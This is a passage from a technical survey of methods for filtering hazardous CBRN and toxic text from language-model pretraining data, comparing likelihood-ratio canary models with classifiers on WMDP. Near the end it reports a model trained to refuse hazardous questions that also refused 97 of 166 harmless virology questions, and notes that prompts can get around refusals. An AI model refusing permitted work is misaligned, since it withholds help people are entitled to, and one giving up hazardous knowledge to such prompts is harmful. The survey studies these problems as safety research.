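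The other project is Salamandra, a family of models for European languages from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), its web text came from 20 snapshots processed with the same scoring software. In Salamandra's data documentation, the developers acknowledge that finding all adult content is nearly impossible without filtering too much. *ALIA 40b*, which describes a related model with 40 billion parameters, reports that the developers later replaced this web text with a collection of educational pages.

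This approach remains unusual. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and sorted the methods for reducing harmful content into eight types. None of the eight scores documents by their likelihood under a model trained on harmful text. Even *mOSCAR* (2024), a later corpus of text and images in the OSCAR family, finds adult pages by searching for patterns of English words. *mOSCAR* removes about 0.5% of documents this way and accepts the loss of some safe ones.

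A more informative follow-up paired a harm-trained model with a clean one. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KenLM*, trained a "good" n-gram model on research papers and textbook-style text, and a "bad" one on tweets and spam. They standardized the two perplexities, so that each had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and combined them as

$$0.7\,z_{\text{good}} - 0.3\,z_{\text{bad}}$$

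Text with a low score is kept. The score is close to a likelihood ratio, but it subtracts perplexities instead of losses and gives the good model more weight. The researchers scored 211 million web pages, kept the 30% with the lowest scores, and counted how many of the pages that another model had rated as educational remained.

| Score used to choose the best 30% | Educational pages kept |
|---|---|
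| Random choice | 30% |
| Bad model alone | 34% |
| Good model alone | 71% |
| Good model and a bad model trained on toxic text | 73% |
| Good model and a bad model trained on tweets and spam | 82% |

The bad model alone was barely better than chance, but it helped a lot in combination. A bad model trained on hate speech and profanity helped much less. Kim and colleagues suggest that such text differs too much from ordinary web pages to be useful for this purpose. But their test measures how much good text the filter keeps, not how much harmful text it removes, so a model trained on hate speech might be the better choice for removing hate speech.

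### Lessons for technical hazards

Some of these lessons should apply to any kind of harmful text. The filters that Jansen and colleagues applied to OSCAR all scored 89% or more on prepared test sets, but then either flagged most of the web or missed most of the labeled pages in a new file. To find out how well a hazard filter performs, a developer should run it on a random sample of the actual corpus and have experts read documents on both sides of the cut-off. Ngo and colleagues did this, and their human labels are more useful than any of the F1 scores, even though they make the filter look much worse.

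A harm-trained reference model also detects only the kinds of harm in its training text. This is probably a bigger problem for weapons than for pornography, because developers can easily collect tens of thousands of adult pages but probably not that many documents on making nerve agents. The small version of the n-gram model, trained on 2,634 documents, reached a macro F1 of only 78%, even on the validation documents that Jansen and colleagues used to choose its threshold. Starting from a pretrained model should reduce the amount of harmful text required, because it already models ordinary language and has to learn only what is particular to the harmful examples.

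The n-gram model itself is unlikely to help much here. It can detect pornography by its distinctive vocabulary, but like the Wikipedia filters, it processes too few words at a time to identify what a laboratory procedure is for.

The trigger phrases would also need to change, because the ones that worked expressed an opinion and laboratory protocols don't. A developer could append a sentence such as "These steps would make the virus spread more easily", but that sentence would also follow naturally from a biosafety report or a news article. A more technical phrase might separate the documents better, but writing one would take expert knowledge, and the phrase could itself be hazardous. Reading only the first 384 tokens would cause further errors, because in a scientific paper these usually cover the abstract and part of the introduction, while the dangerous details are more likely to be in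 the methods.

A partial filter is also more useful against toxicity than against technical knowledge. Toxicity depends on how often a model writes something offensive and how offensive it is, so removing even half of the toxic pages can help. Technical knowledge can remain in a few documents that are left, so a filter with 61% recall might leave a model able to answer most of the questions it could have answered without filtering.

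Developers may not need to remove toxic text. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) cites Ngo and colleagues as an example of removal and instead proposes adding information about toxicity to the training data, so that the model learns to tell toxic text from other text. That can work for tone, but instructions for making a weapon would still be in the training data even if they were labeled.

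## A trial on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear text

Only one published study appears to have tried a harm-trained reference model on text about weapons. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of finding documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in pretraining data, including a likelihood filter. They then pretrained models on filtered data, but used an ordinary classifier to filter it. The trial therefore gives some evidence about how well a likelihood score identifies weapons text, but none about how filtering with that score affects a model.

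### How the canary model works

Chen and colleagues call their likelihood method holdout loss. It compares a base model's predictions of a document with those of a canary model trained on harmful CBRN text. If the canary model's perplexity is well below the base model's, the filter labels the document harmful. The name comes from the reducible holdout loss of Mindermann and colleagues. But both models stay fixed during scoring here, so the method is closer to the cross-entropy difference of Moore and Lewis.

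Chen and colleagues don't specify how they compare the two perplexities, and the choice affects which documents get flagged. Suppose the canary model lowers the perplexity of one document from 3 to 2.5 and of another from 30 to 25. The ratio is 1.2 in both cases, so the difference in loss is the same, about 0.18. Subtracting the perplexities instead gives 0.5 and 5. A filter that required a fixed gap in perplexity would flag too much text that is merely hard to predict.

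They built the canary model in two ways. For the fine-tuned version, they trained a base model further on harmful documents with ordinary next-token prediction. For the prompted version, they put harmful documents in the prompt of a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, but after several pages about nerve agents, the model gives higher probabilities to words common in such text. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* uses much the same shortcut to choose good fine-tuning data.

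The prompted version is nearly the trigger-phrase method of Ngo and colleagues in reverse. They measured how likely a phrase is to follow a document, while the prompted canary model measures how much more likely a document becomes after some harmful examples. By the Bayes' rule argument given for trigger phrases, the two scores would rank documents identically if the model were ideal and the documents equally long. The harmful examples act as one very long trigger phrase, which helps with technical hazards because nobody has to write a sentence that sums up what makes a protocol dangerous.

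The examples also convey ordinary features such as language, format and genre. A base model given a laboratory protocol with no introduction has to infer the kind of text from the first few lines, but the canary model's prompt already contains several protocols. Harmless protocols, especially short ones, would therefore look somewhat more harmful than they are. Putting harmless protocols in the base model's prompt should cancel part of this effect, but Chen and colleagues don't mention doing so.

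### The rival scorers and their costs

Chen and colleagues compared holdout loss with four other kinds of scorer. Two of them use a "constitution", a written description of the content to remove.

| Scorer | How it scores a document | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | A model reads the constitution and flags text that violates it | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss, both versions | Canary model's perplexity compared with the base model's | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
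| Fine-tuned classifier | A model trained on labeled harmful and harmless text gives a score | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| FastText | A simple classifier adds up learned values for words and word pairs | No language model |
| Named-entity matching | A program measures the density of names from a list of harmful CBRN terms | No model |

The rows run roughly from most to least expensive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a general-purpose Anthropic model from 2024, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is a smaller, cheaper one. FastText costs orders of magnitude less than even the fine-tuned classifier. Chen and colleagues also tried a second version of the prompted classifier, whose constitution focused on a different aspect of CBRN content.

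They ruled out using Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole corpus because it would take too much computation. The problem is worse for holdout loss, because every document must go through two models. Scoring text with one model takes about a third as much computation as training that model on it, so filtering a corpus with two models would take about two-thirds as much as training one model of the same size on all of it.

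This objection applies to using such a large model, not to the method. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found useful text using a pair of models with only 150 million parameters each. A pair that small would use a tiny fraction of the compute of a large training run. But it might not recognize weapons text well enough, since Ngo and colleagues found that scorers of 128 and 355 million parameters didn't work reliably with trigger phrases. Chen and colleagues report no smaller canary model, so the question remains open.

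### A test set written by a language model

Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for comparing the scorers, so they generated some. They made the harmless half of the test set by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and the harmful half by having a helpful-only version of the same model answer CBRN questions from WMDP.

The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and the fine-tuned classifier came second with 0.94, so neither version of holdout loss can have scored above 0.94. Chen and colleagues show the other results only in a bar chart and don't discuss them. They left named-entity matching out of this test because that method is meant to catch only some kinds of harm.

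A small classifier trained on labeled examples did at least as well as the losses of a much larger model. One likely reason is that the classifier learned from both harmful and harmless examples, while a canary model learns only from harmful ones and relies on the base model to represent all other text.

Both halves of the test set are scientific prose, so they are harder to tell apart than weapons text and recipes or poems. A scorer that flagged everything would have a precision of 50% on a balanced set and an F1 of only 0.67. The two best scorers must therefore have learned more than how to recognize scientific text. This matters because most developers would not accept a filter that removed all chemistry and biology.

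But the harmless half probably contains little of the benign text that is hardest to tell from hazardous text. Answers to general chemistry and biology questions are very different from a review of influenza transmission, a biosafety manual or a history of nerve agents. MMLU's virology questions would be closest to such text, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether they included them. A scorer could do well on this test by flagging every document that discusses a dangerous pathogen in detail, whether or not the details would help an attacker.

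The harmful half has the opposite problem. Because the WMDP questions are only a proxy for weapons knowledge, many correct answers could presumably appear in an ordinary virology textbook. Flagging one of them counts as a success, although a vaccine researcher might consider it a false alarm. WMDP also has no nuclear or radiological questions, so the test omits two of the four categories that Chen and colleagues set out to remove.

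Which model wrote each document could also affect the results for holdout loss in particular. The ordinary model wrote the harmless documents and the helpful-only model wrote the harmful ones, so the two halves may differ slightly in style. The prompted canary model is also a helpful-only model, so it might predict the harmful half better partly because a similar model wrote it, an advantage it would not have on web pages. But a model usually finds its own kind of writing easy to predict, so both losses would be low, leaving less room for a difference between them. The F1 scores for holdout loss could therefore be higher or lower than they would be on real documents.

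Even a scorer that kept its F1 of 0.94 on real scientific text would make many mistakes. If precision and recall were both 94% on a balanced test set, the scorer would wrongly flag 6% of harmless documents. Suppose one scientific document in a thousand is hazardous. The scorer would then flag about 61 of every thousand, and 60 of those would be harmless. A developer can choose a stricter threshold, but the test set is too artificial to show how much that would lower recall.

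Chen and colleagues read samples of real documents flagged as harmful and judged that the text matched what they wanted to remove. They don't report how many samples they read, and a review of flagged text can't show how much harmful text the filter missed.

### The pretraining runs

Chen and colleagues used the fine-tuned classifier to score the whole corpus because it was nearly as accurate as the prompted one and much cheaper. They tried three filters built around it:

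1. The fine-tuned classifier alone.
2. The fine-tuned classifier and named-entity matching, each flagging documents in parallel.
3. The fine-tuned classifier followed by the prompted classifier as a second step.

For each filter, they pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise, the filtered model might have done worse simply because it trained on less text.

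They reported multiple-choice results as a relative score, which is the share of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing that the filtered model kept.

The fine-tuned classifier alone gave the best results overall. Filtering at a threshold of 0.939 on its score lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. This cut the margin over guessing by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points, for a relative score of 0.67. Scores did not fall significantly on any of the tests of harmless abilities, which covered chemistry and biology, MMLU as a whole, mathematics, code and prose. The mathematics results were noisy, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, scores fell mainly in chemistry and biology.

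Chen and colleagues give an uncertainty of ±0.4 for each accuracy, so the fall of 2.9 points is about five times the combined uncertainty. But they don't explain what the ±0.4 covers. WMDP has 1,681 questions on biology and chemistry. If they used all of these, the fall would amount to about 49 questions, and ordinary sampling error for one model would be about 1.2 points. Some of the sampling error cancels because both models answer the same questions, so the effect is probably real. The "third" is still a rough figure, and Chen and colleagues picked the threshold from several they had tried.

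The unfiltered model was also weak. It scored 33.7%, well below the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. Filtering can't lower the score much when a model knows so little of the tested material, so these runs can't show how the filter would affect a model that scores 70 or 80%. A larger model might learn more from the hazardous documents that the filter missed, or depend more on the ones that the filter removed.

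The benign results also need careful interpretation. For prose and code, Chen and colleagues define the score as 2 minus the ratio of filtered to unfiltered perplexity. A 3% rise in perplexity would therefore lower the score only to 0.97, a change barely visible on a chart. Yet in Marion and colleagues' pruning experiments, the best methods differed from no pruning by only about 1%.

Chen and colleagues call the model "medium" in size but don't give its number of parameters or the share of the corpus that the filter removed, which makes it hard to compare their filter with others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a common obstacle, since the documents developers publish about their models often leave out how much data they filtered and how much computation the filtering took.

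O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, was still encouraged, noting in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the two teams had reached the same broad conclusion by different methods, and that this is hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. However, the agreement is about filtering in general and doesn't extend to likelihood scores.

### The best scorer on synthetic text did not help

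Adding named-entity matching did not consistently improve filtering, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most documents that contained the listed names. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step made the results worse, although it had ranked first on the synthetic test. Filtering then raised the WMDP score slightly instead of lowering it.

The slight rise may be due to chance, since each accuracy is uncertain by ±0.4 points, which makes a relative score near 1 uncertain by about 0.065. The failure to lower the score needs a better explanation than chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that the definition of harm may be too subtle to put into a prompt. A fine-tuned classifier can learn distinctions from examples even if nobody has managed to write those distinctions down.

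Another possibility is that the two-step filter removed too little. If the prompted classifier only reviewed documents that the first classifier had flagged, it could clear documents but not flag new ones. Any hazardous document it cleared by mistake would return to the corpus. Chen and colleagues don't report how many documents each filter removed, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the choice of documents and how much from their number.

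They ran neither version of holdout loss in pretraining, alone or in combination. Its ranking below the top two is therefore based entirely on the synthetic test, which had failed to predict which filter would work. The comparison is imperfect because they never ran the prompted classifier alone in pretraining. Still, the 0.02 gap in F1 between the two best scorers was not a useful guide to the final models, and there is no reason to trust the rest of the ranking more.

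If the fine-tuned classifier did better on real text because it learned from examples, a fine-tuned canary model might benefit too, since it also learns from documents and not from a written definition. But it might just as easily do worse, particularly if its training documents were synthetic. It would then learn how a language model writes about weapons, and could miss an old scanned manual on the same subject. Chen and colleagues don't say where the canary model's documents came from.

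### Related scores since then

No later study appears to have run a canary model on weapons text. Rathi, a researcher at Anthropic, returned to pretraining filters in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). That paper again relied on trained classifiers, and it used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) presents the most similar method, which is designed to fine-tune a model on a new task without making it less safe. The researchers train one reference model on harmful data and another on good examples of the task. They score each token by the difference between the two models' losses, and use the score to decide which tokens the final model should learn from.

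Chen and colleagues compare the canary model with a general model, so a harmless virology review looks suspicious. A developer could instead compare the canary model with one trained on benign virology and chemistry. Both models would then predict the shared vocabulary well, and more of the remaining difference between their predictions should come from the hazardous content. Nobody appears to have tried this on weapons text, and it would need a good collection of harmless text that resembles the hazardous text.

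*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) uses two scoring models to choose which tokens a trained model should forget. In one version, the first scoring model is trained on all the data and the second only on the data to keep. When their probabilities for a token differ by more than a threshold, the procedure makes the main model forget that token and the two on either side of it.

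They compared this with applying the same forgetting procedure to every token, using a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. Both methods removed nearly all of the unwanted text. On the fictional authors that the model was supposed to remember, the score rose from 0.39 with every token to 0.44 when simple n-gram models chose the tokens, and to 0.48 when 7-billion-parameter models did. Scores on real-world facts fell from 0.73 to 0.62 and 0.57, respectively, but stayed above the original model's 0.55.

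Even n-gram models could pick out useful tokens, which is encouraging, but their task was much easier than a canary model's. They had trained on the text that the main model was to forget, whereas a filter has to recognize documents outside its training data. A fixed threshold on the gap in probability also works better for common words than for technical ones. If a rare chemical name's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the gap is only about 0.001, but the loss falls by 6.9. A score based on losses would detect this increase, but the threshold on probabilities probably would not.

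Chen and colleagues suggested that future work instead use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a model's performance on a chosen test. This is closer to what a developer wants to know than resemblance to harmful text. *Bergson* (2026) introduces a software library for such estimates and includes a trial on biosecurity. The researchers took a model that O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained on strongly filtered text and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the documents supplied with WMDP. They estimated each token's influence on WMDP biology questions, removed the most influential 10%, and trained again.

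The loss on the test questions rose by 0.062, while removing 10% of tokens at random raised it by 0.003. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a rise of 0.062 means the typical probability of the correct answer fell by about 6%. The estimates clearly found tokens that mattered, but in a small dataset made up mostly of relevant text. Finding such tokens in a web corpus would be much harder. It would take less compute to use the estimates to check a canary model, by testing whether the tokens with the largest differences in loss are also the most influential.

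Anthropic has also explored ways to avoid discarding the text. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, and it describes an alternative that AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The method adds a removable module to the model for each kind of dual-use knowledge. When the model trains on virology, for example, only the virology module learns. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting the module after training worked about as well as filtering, as measured by how well the models predicted text. Developers would still need a way to sort documents into modules, and a module for hazardous virology would need a scorer that can separate hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

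## Why benign text with the same vocabulary is removed too

A scorer has trouble separating hazardous virology from ordinary virology because most of a hazardous paper is ordinary virology. Its introduction, cell cultures and statistics could appear in a vaccine study. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) rated the sentences in the biology papers that WMDP supplies as hazardous material, on a scale from clinical language to language about manipulating organisms. Only 40.5% of the collection reached the level of the hazardous questions they had generated from it. This figure is rough because the scale depends on their choice of keywords, but it suggests that more than half of the text is unremarkable even in papers that experts chose for their hazard.

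### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A hazardous paper has 1,000 tokens, and a harm-trained reference model predicts all of them better than a general model does, because it has trained on a lot of text from the field. On 950 tokens that could just as well appear in a harmless paper, its loss is lower by 0.4 nats each (nats are the units of loss with natural logarithms). On the other 50, which carry the hazardous content, its loss is lower by 2.0 nats each. The paper's likelihood-ratio score is the average of these gains:

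$$\frac{950 \times 0.4 + 50 \times 2.0}{1000} = 0.48$$

A benign review in the same field contains only shared tokens, so it scores 0.40. Each hazardous token gains five times as much as a shared one, but hazardous tokens are so rare that they raise the average by only 0.08.

Suppose benign papers' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the median score of hazardous papers is 0.48. A threshold of 0.48 would then flag half of the hazardous papers and about 21% of the benign ones. In a collection of a million benign papers and 1,000 hazardous ones, the filter would flag 212,000 benign papers and 500 hazardous ones, so about 0.2% of the flagged papers would be hazardous.

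Lowering the threshold to catch more hazardous papers soon removes too many harmless ones. If the hazardous scores have the same spread as the benign ones, catching 90% of the hazardous papers requires a threshold of about 0.35. This is below the average benign score, so the filter would discard 68% of the harmless papers in the field.

### A comparison model from the same field

Comparing the harm-trained model with one trained on benign papers from the same field would cancel the gain on the 950 shared tokens. If the 50 hazardous tokens still gain 2.0 nats each, the hazardous paper scores 0.10 nats per token and the benign review scores 0.

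The gap between the two has hardly changed, from 0.08 to 0.10. The improvement has to come from a smaller spread. With a general comparison model, benign papers probably differ in score mainly because some are closer than others to the subjects the harm-trained model knows best. A comparison model that knows the same subjects should cancel much of this variation. With thresholds that catch half of the hazardous papers, the results depend heavily on how much of it cancels:

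| Comparison model | Spread of benign scores | Benign papers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.10 | 21% | 0.2% |
| Same field | 0.10 | 16% | 0.3% |
| Same field | 0.05 | 2.3% | 2% |
| Same field | 0.03 | 0.04% | 54% |

The last row is the reason to try the method, but it rests on several optimistic assumptions. The variance of the benign scores has to fall by 91%. The benign model must also predict the hazardous tokens no better than the general model does, although many of them are presumably terms from the same field. If it predicts them 0.4 nats better, the gap returns to 0.08 and precision drops to about 12%.

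Assuming a normal distribution may also underestimate how much benign text is removed, because this threshold is more than three standard deviations above the benign average and real scores may include more extreme values than a normal distribution would. Suppose 1% of the benign papers, such as biosafety studies, have the same distribution of scores as hazardous text. Half of these would exceed the threshold, and precision would fall to about 8%.

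Precision also depends on how rare hazardous papers are, which nobody knows. The odds that a flagged paper is hazardous are

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{share of benign papers flagged}} \times \frac{\text{number of hazardous papers}}{\text{number of benign papers}}$$

The first fraction is about 2.4 for the general comparison model and nearly 1,200 for the best-matched one. If there is one hazardous paper for every 10,000 benign ones, even the best-matched filter has a precision of only about 10%.

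There is no test on hazardous text, so the closest evidence comes from bacterial DNA. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on short DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tried to use its likelihood to recognize sequences from classes that scientists discovered later. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence, which is a poor indicator of whether its class is new. They therefore trained a second model on copies of the same DNA with some of the letters randomly replaced, which damaged the distinctive patterns but still let the model learn the general statistics. They then scored each sequence by the ratio of the two models' likelihoods.

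Ren and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random familiar sequence scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, where guessing gives 0.5. The ratio raised AUROC on DNA sequences from 0.626 to 0.755. In the invented example, the matched model would raise the equivalent figure from 0.71 to 0.99 if both kinds of paper had the same spread. The ratio did reach 0.99 when it was used to separate pictures of clothing from pictures of handwritten digits. But the DNA result is probably the better guide to virology papers, because the old and new bacterial classes are close relatives, while clothing and digits are very different. Even with the ratio, a threshold that identified 80% of one kind of DNA sequence misclassified 47% of the other.

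*Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) applied the same idea to dialogue, replacing words at random to make the training text for the second model. A hazard filter could do the same without collecting benign papers. But the altered text would still contain most of the hazardous terms, so the subtraction would probably cancel some of the signal the developer wants. Training the second model on real benign papers seems better.

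*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared language-model likelihood with methods based on a classifier's confidence, using 14 pairs of English datasets. Likelihood was consistently better at detecting changes in background features such as style, but worse at detecting changes in meaning. A hazardous paper and its benign look-alike differ in meaning but hardly at all in style, so likelihood may be poorly suited to telling them apart.

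### How much comes from word counts alone

One way to find out how far a perplexity score depends on vocabulary is to remove everything else from it. Seo and colleagues did this while looking for a cheaper filter. Their method ignores the order of the words and runs no language model:

1. Count how often each token occurs in a sample of the corpus. Its share of all tokens is its prior, $p(t)$.
2. For each document, compute the mean of $\log p(t)$ over its tokens, and the standard deviation of $p(t)$.
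3. Find the median of each number over the whole corpus.
4. Discard the documents farthest from either median until half of the corpus remains.

The idea is that normal prose has a fairly steady balance between very common words, such as "the" and "is", and rarer words that carry the content. A page of line breaks has too many common tokens, and a list of product names has too few.

The whole procedure took about 15 minutes, compared with 216 GPU-hours for perplexity pruning on the same corpus. Over 20 tasks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 9.20 with the frequency filter and 8.22 with perplexity pruning. For the 137-million-parameter model, the averages were 6.65 and 5.26. Perplexity pruning was slightly better for the larger model on world knowledge and commonsense reasoning, and the frequency filter's lead came from language understanding and symbolic problems. The gain in quality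 is less certain than the difference in speed because all the scores are close to what guessing would produce.

Seo and colleagues also checked whether the two methods choose the same documents. They compared the 10% of documents with the most extreme perplexity to the 10% with the most extreme mean log-frequency. Nearly half of the documents in each group were also in the other, while chance would give 10%. Shuffling a document's words would not change its mean log-frequency, so much of what perplexity detects at the extremes must be surface vocabulary.

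This doesn't mean that half of every perplexity score is vocabulary, because the extreme scores come largely from noise, such as foreign text and strings of symbols, which word counts easily identify. Hazardous and benign papers are both well-formed prose with similar proportions of common and rare words. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can't detect nonsense with a normal balance of words, whereas perplexity catches some of it. Perplexity therefore also reflects how words fit together, and a hazard filter would depend on that information.

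They also ran a test that happens to show how much a few unusual words change an average. They inserted made-up rare terms, each two tokens long, into 1,000 passages of 512 tokens from near the middle of the frequency ranking. Every passage stayed in the middle half of the ranking with six terms inserted, but a third left it with nine. For comparison, they found that a Wikipedia article uses its own title only about once per 512 tokens. A paper could therefore name a dangerous strain several times on a page without much effect on this score, while a harmless list of rare species would stand out.

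Rarity alone can make harmless text look like noise. When Seo and colleagues mixed Chinese text into an English corpus at a ratio of 1 to 100, their filter classified nearly all of the Chinese text as outliers. At 20 to 100, it treated Chinese text about the same as any other. Text from a small scientific field with its own vocabulary might also be classified as outliers, though to a lesser extent.

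An older method in their comparison, DSIR, is even closer to a canary model. It scores a document by how much more probable its short word sequences are in a chosen collection than in the raw corpus, a likelihood ratio based only on counts. A developer could compute the same ratio from hazardous and benign papers and compare its ranking with the canary model's. If the rankings nearly agreed, the two large language models would be doing little more than matching keywords.

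### What real filters remove

Existing filters show how much harmless text can be removed because it shares vocabulary with hazardous text, although none of those described here uses likelihood. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from papers labeled hazardous in WMDP. They kept the 6,178 terms that were frequent enough in those papers relative to general biology papers, and removed every document that contained at least two of them. The list includes "bioinformatics", "viral evolution" and the name of an enzyme that laboratories everywhere use to copy DNA.

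On a test set made up mostly of biology papers and rewritten versions of them, the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. Given the makeup of the set, the list must have flagged about 53% of the harmless documents. Precision fell to 44% when O'Brien and colleagues added web pages, but the list had already flagged these pages, so some of the fall was inevitable.

The list removed 8.42% of the documents in the pretraining corpus. Even if one web document in a hundred contained the kind of knowledge the list was meant to remove, at most 12% of the removed documents could have contained it.

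O'Brien and colleagues also tried a milder filter, in which a trained classifier reviews the documents that the list flags. They print twelve randomly chosen documents that this filter removed. One is about a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, another covers oil prices during the pandemic, and a third is a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. Several others are ordinary medical papers, including a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease. None of the twelve looks useful for making a weapon. They say their filters probably have high false-positive rates, though they didn't measure precision on the real corpus. General benchmark scores hardly changed, but their MMLU scores leave out virology.

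Audits of filters for other kinds of harm have found similar problems. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two word lists and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl. Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. For example, one classifier flagged a description of how people examine warts, which one of the students wanted to keep as health information.

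The 11.5% figure can't be taken as the filters' precision on the web, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and the two students disagreed with each other on 15% of their judgments. Still, the filters clearly flagged mostly harmless text, as did Ngo and colleagues' filter, according to human labels.

The audit also shows how a word list can flag text because of its topic. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of virus names would presumably flag benign writing about virology in much the same way.

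Harmless discussion of a dangerous subject can also be more common than harmful text about it. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o in *Towards Safer Pretraining* to sort pages from three web corpora into safe, topical and toxic. Topical pages, which discuss subjects such as suicide or extremism without promoting them, made up 3.4 to 10.6% of the corpora, while toxic pages made up 2.1 to 4.1%. The imbalance should be much larger for biological weapons, because microbiologists publish far more papers than weapon makers do.

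Mendu and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels. Its precision was 92% for sexual content but only 59% for hate and violence. Most of the false alarms were pages that report a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. Such a page can contain the words the classifier is meant to find, and only the surrounding text shows that it is harmless. Mendu and colleagues argue that perplexity thresholds also miss this kind of context.

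### Smaller pieces and more context

Scoring short passages instead of whole papers dilutes the hazardous tokens less. Suppose all 50 hazardous tokens in the example are in one 100-token passage. That passage scores 1.2 relative to the general model, and a benign passage scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, ten times as large as for the whole paper.

However, short passages also vary more, and a 1,000-token paper contains ten of them, so each paper has ten chances of a false alarm. If the spread in the example comes entirely from chance variation between tokens, it grows from 0.1 to about 0.32 for a passage. A threshold of 1.2 would then flag about 5.6% of benign papers, which is better than 21% but still gives a precision of only 0.9%. If the spread comes entirely from differences in topic between papers, it doesn't grow at all, and false alarms almost disappear. The real false-alarm rate is probably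 somewhere in between.

All of this assumes that the hazardous tokens are close together, as they might be in a methods section. If they are scattered evenly through the paper, each passage contains only five, so the gap is 0.08 again. The spread may be larger, however, so scoring passages could make the filter worse.

Scoring single tokens takes this further, so that a false alarm removes a few words instead of a whole paper. Rathi and Radford filter at this level with trained classifiers. Filtering with likelihoods is difficult here because one token's loss is very noisy, since it depends on the author's choice among synonyms as well as on the content. Many tokens are also hazardous only in combination. A temperature or an incubation time is harmless on its own, and a harm-trained model may not predict it any better than a benign model does.

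More context could help with such cases. With an ordinary language model, later text can't change the score of an earlier sentence. If a paper describes altering a virus and explains two sentences later that the alteration made it harmless, the explanation doesn't affect the description's score. Models like BERT, which fill in hidden words, use the text on both sides. A developer could train a harmful and a benign version of such a model and compare their losses in the usual way. Hiding one token at a time to score a paper is slow, because a 1,000-token paper takes 1,000 runs of each model. No published work appears to have tried this on hazardous text.

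Longer context may bring only modest gains, though. When Mendu and colleagues gave their classifier 1,024 tokens of each page instead of 512, its F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.85.

### Knowledge with two uses

Some of the overlap between hazardous and benign text comes from weaknesses in the scorer, and better training can reduce it. To look for this overlap inside a 14-billion-parameter model, Lee and colleagues recorded the model's internal state just before it answered each question in WMDP's biology section and MMLU's virology section, then reduced these states from 5,120 dimensions to two. The region that held 90% of the WMDP questions also held 43% of the virology questions. Two dimensions can't show every difference, so the questions are probably easier to tell apart than this figure suggests.

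Their training results support that. A model trained only to refuse hazardous questions also refused 97 of the 166 virology questions. When they also trained it to predict the hazardous answers after a special marker, it refused only 33. Across 24 further runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively. By analogy, a canary model trained on plenty of accurate hazardous text might distinguish it from ordinary virology better than one trained on a few poor examples.

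No amount of training removes the rest of the overlap, because some text is useful for both harmless and harmful purposes. One WMDP question is about which mutations appeared when the H5N1 flu virus spread through the air between mammals. A surveillance laboratory needs the answer to recognize a dangerous strain early, and an attacker could want it to create one. A filter can give a sentence containing that answer only one score. The argument that a likelihood ratio makes the fewest possible errors holds only if each document is either harmful or harmless, but whether this sentence is harmful depends on who reads it.

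Even with a better scorer, the developer has to decide whether the benefit of dual-use text to researchers is worth the risk. Chen and colleagues call it an open question how far data filtering can target harmful information when some of it is dual-use. Rathi and Radford agree that dual-use information is hard to filter well, but they still consider filtering the safer option while protections added after pretraining remain weak. They also point out that a developer could restore the removed material through further training at a reasonable cost. A biology laboratory might then get a model trained on the virology papers, while the public gets one trained without them.

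Lee and colleagues prefer to keep the text and put the special marker before each hazardous sentence. After their main model was further trained to refuse, its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below guessing because it declined to answer most of them. Its average on the biology, virology and non-science parts of MMLU fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. The model still learns from harmless sentences marked by mistake, so errors by the scorer do much less damage with marking than with deletion. But the hazardous knowledge stays in the model. Chen and colleagues object that users might extract it with prompts that get around the refusals, and Lee and colleagues claim protection only when the developer keeps the model's parameters private.

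## How trained classifiers and token-level filters do on the same task

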